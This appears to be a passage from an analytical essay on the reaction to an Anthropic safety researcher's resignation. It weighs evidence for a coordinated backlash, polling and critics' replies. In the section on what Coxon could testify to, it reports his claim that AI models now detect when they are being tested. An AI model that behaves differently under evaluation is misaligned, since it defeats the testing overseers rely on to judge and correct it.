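The accusers also disagree about the purpose of the supposed campaign. Thayer thought its backers wanted to regulate AI into oblivion, which would ruin Anthropic. Other critics thought the companies wanted rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. This second theory doesn't fit well with the one measure Coxon named, a temporary ban on more capable models, because the ban would affect the leading companies first.

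### Who attacked the people who warn?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) asked whether the attacks on Coxon and others came from ordinary sceptics or from a campaign with ties to the AI industry. With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected over 10,000 posts on X through keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts pushing the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

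Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or its political allies, including the super PAC Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. But Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties. Some were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype, a message AI companies would be unlikely to fund.

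The analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation helped spread the attacks. It is much weaker evidence that they coordinated the attacks. Attacks would have increased after a post with over 100 million views even if every critic had acted alone, and Amodei's essay a few days later gave critics another target. Johnston chose accounts because they were attacking, so his data can't show what share of Coxon's critics had such an interest. Keyword searches also miss critics who phrase their objections in unexpected ways.

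Thayer's argument has the same weakness. Both men traced who had promoted a message, found financial connections and inferred a campaign, but people who share an employer or a donor often share opinions. Private instructions, payments for particular posts or identical wording would be better evidence of coordination.

Johnston isn't a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies on safety, and he describes the response to Coxon as a wave of support for a cause he favours. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. A fairer test would run the same searches on both camps and have people classify the posts without knowing which camp each account belongs to.

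### What the public made of it

Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. This measures attention rather than belief, since a person may think about AI more because Coxon frightened her or because she is angry about what she considers a hoax. Johnston gives no figures by party, so the cited results don't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently.

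Politicians' reactions are a poor substitute. Lichtenberg calls them bipartisan, noting that Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell" while Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Ough reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action, most of them Democrats. Both can be right, because a few prominent Republicans can make a mostly Democratic response bipartisan.

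Lichtenberg uses other polls, about data centres, to explain why people were ready to listen. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People with these views already had reasons to dislike the AI industry, so they might welcome an attack on it without being any more convinced by the argument about extinction.

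### What Coxon could testify to

Marcus argued that Coxon was in a position to describe how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus complained that the media rarely separate these two kinds of claims.

Coxon's best testimony is about his daily work and the people around him. He told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that dealing with this is an ordinary part of the job. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told *Wired* that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

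He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners later. His accusation was therefore a judgement about the race rather than a report of a broken rule. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, which could lead readers to expect evidence of hidden wrongdoing that he didn't claim to have.

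Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to wipe out all of humanity, and says he has never seen people who warn of extinction explain this well. He thinks they know very little about how wars work. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, and says that insiders are putting probabilities on things they have no framework for estimating.

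Marcus's reply also has gaps. Coxon hadn't set out his argument, so Marcus presumed it was like Yudkowsky and Soares's and criticised their book instead. In his headline, Marcus also denies that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, whereas Coxon had said that its builders think it could. Someone who put the risk at 4% could accept both statements. And when Marcus tells people not to worry, he too is making a judgement about war and society that goes beyond cognitive science. In his first, milder reaction, which Marshall quotes, Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

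Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that Coxon had absorbed too much of the industry's delusion. That would explain how insiders could be sincere and wrong. It also supports Coxon's main claim, because people who have talked themselves into a fear still feel it.

Axios called the insiders' warnings impossible to validate, but thought it reckless to ignore people who can see models the public can't. Hubinger did not say in his post whether he based his figure on such models, so outsiders couldn't tell why he believed it.
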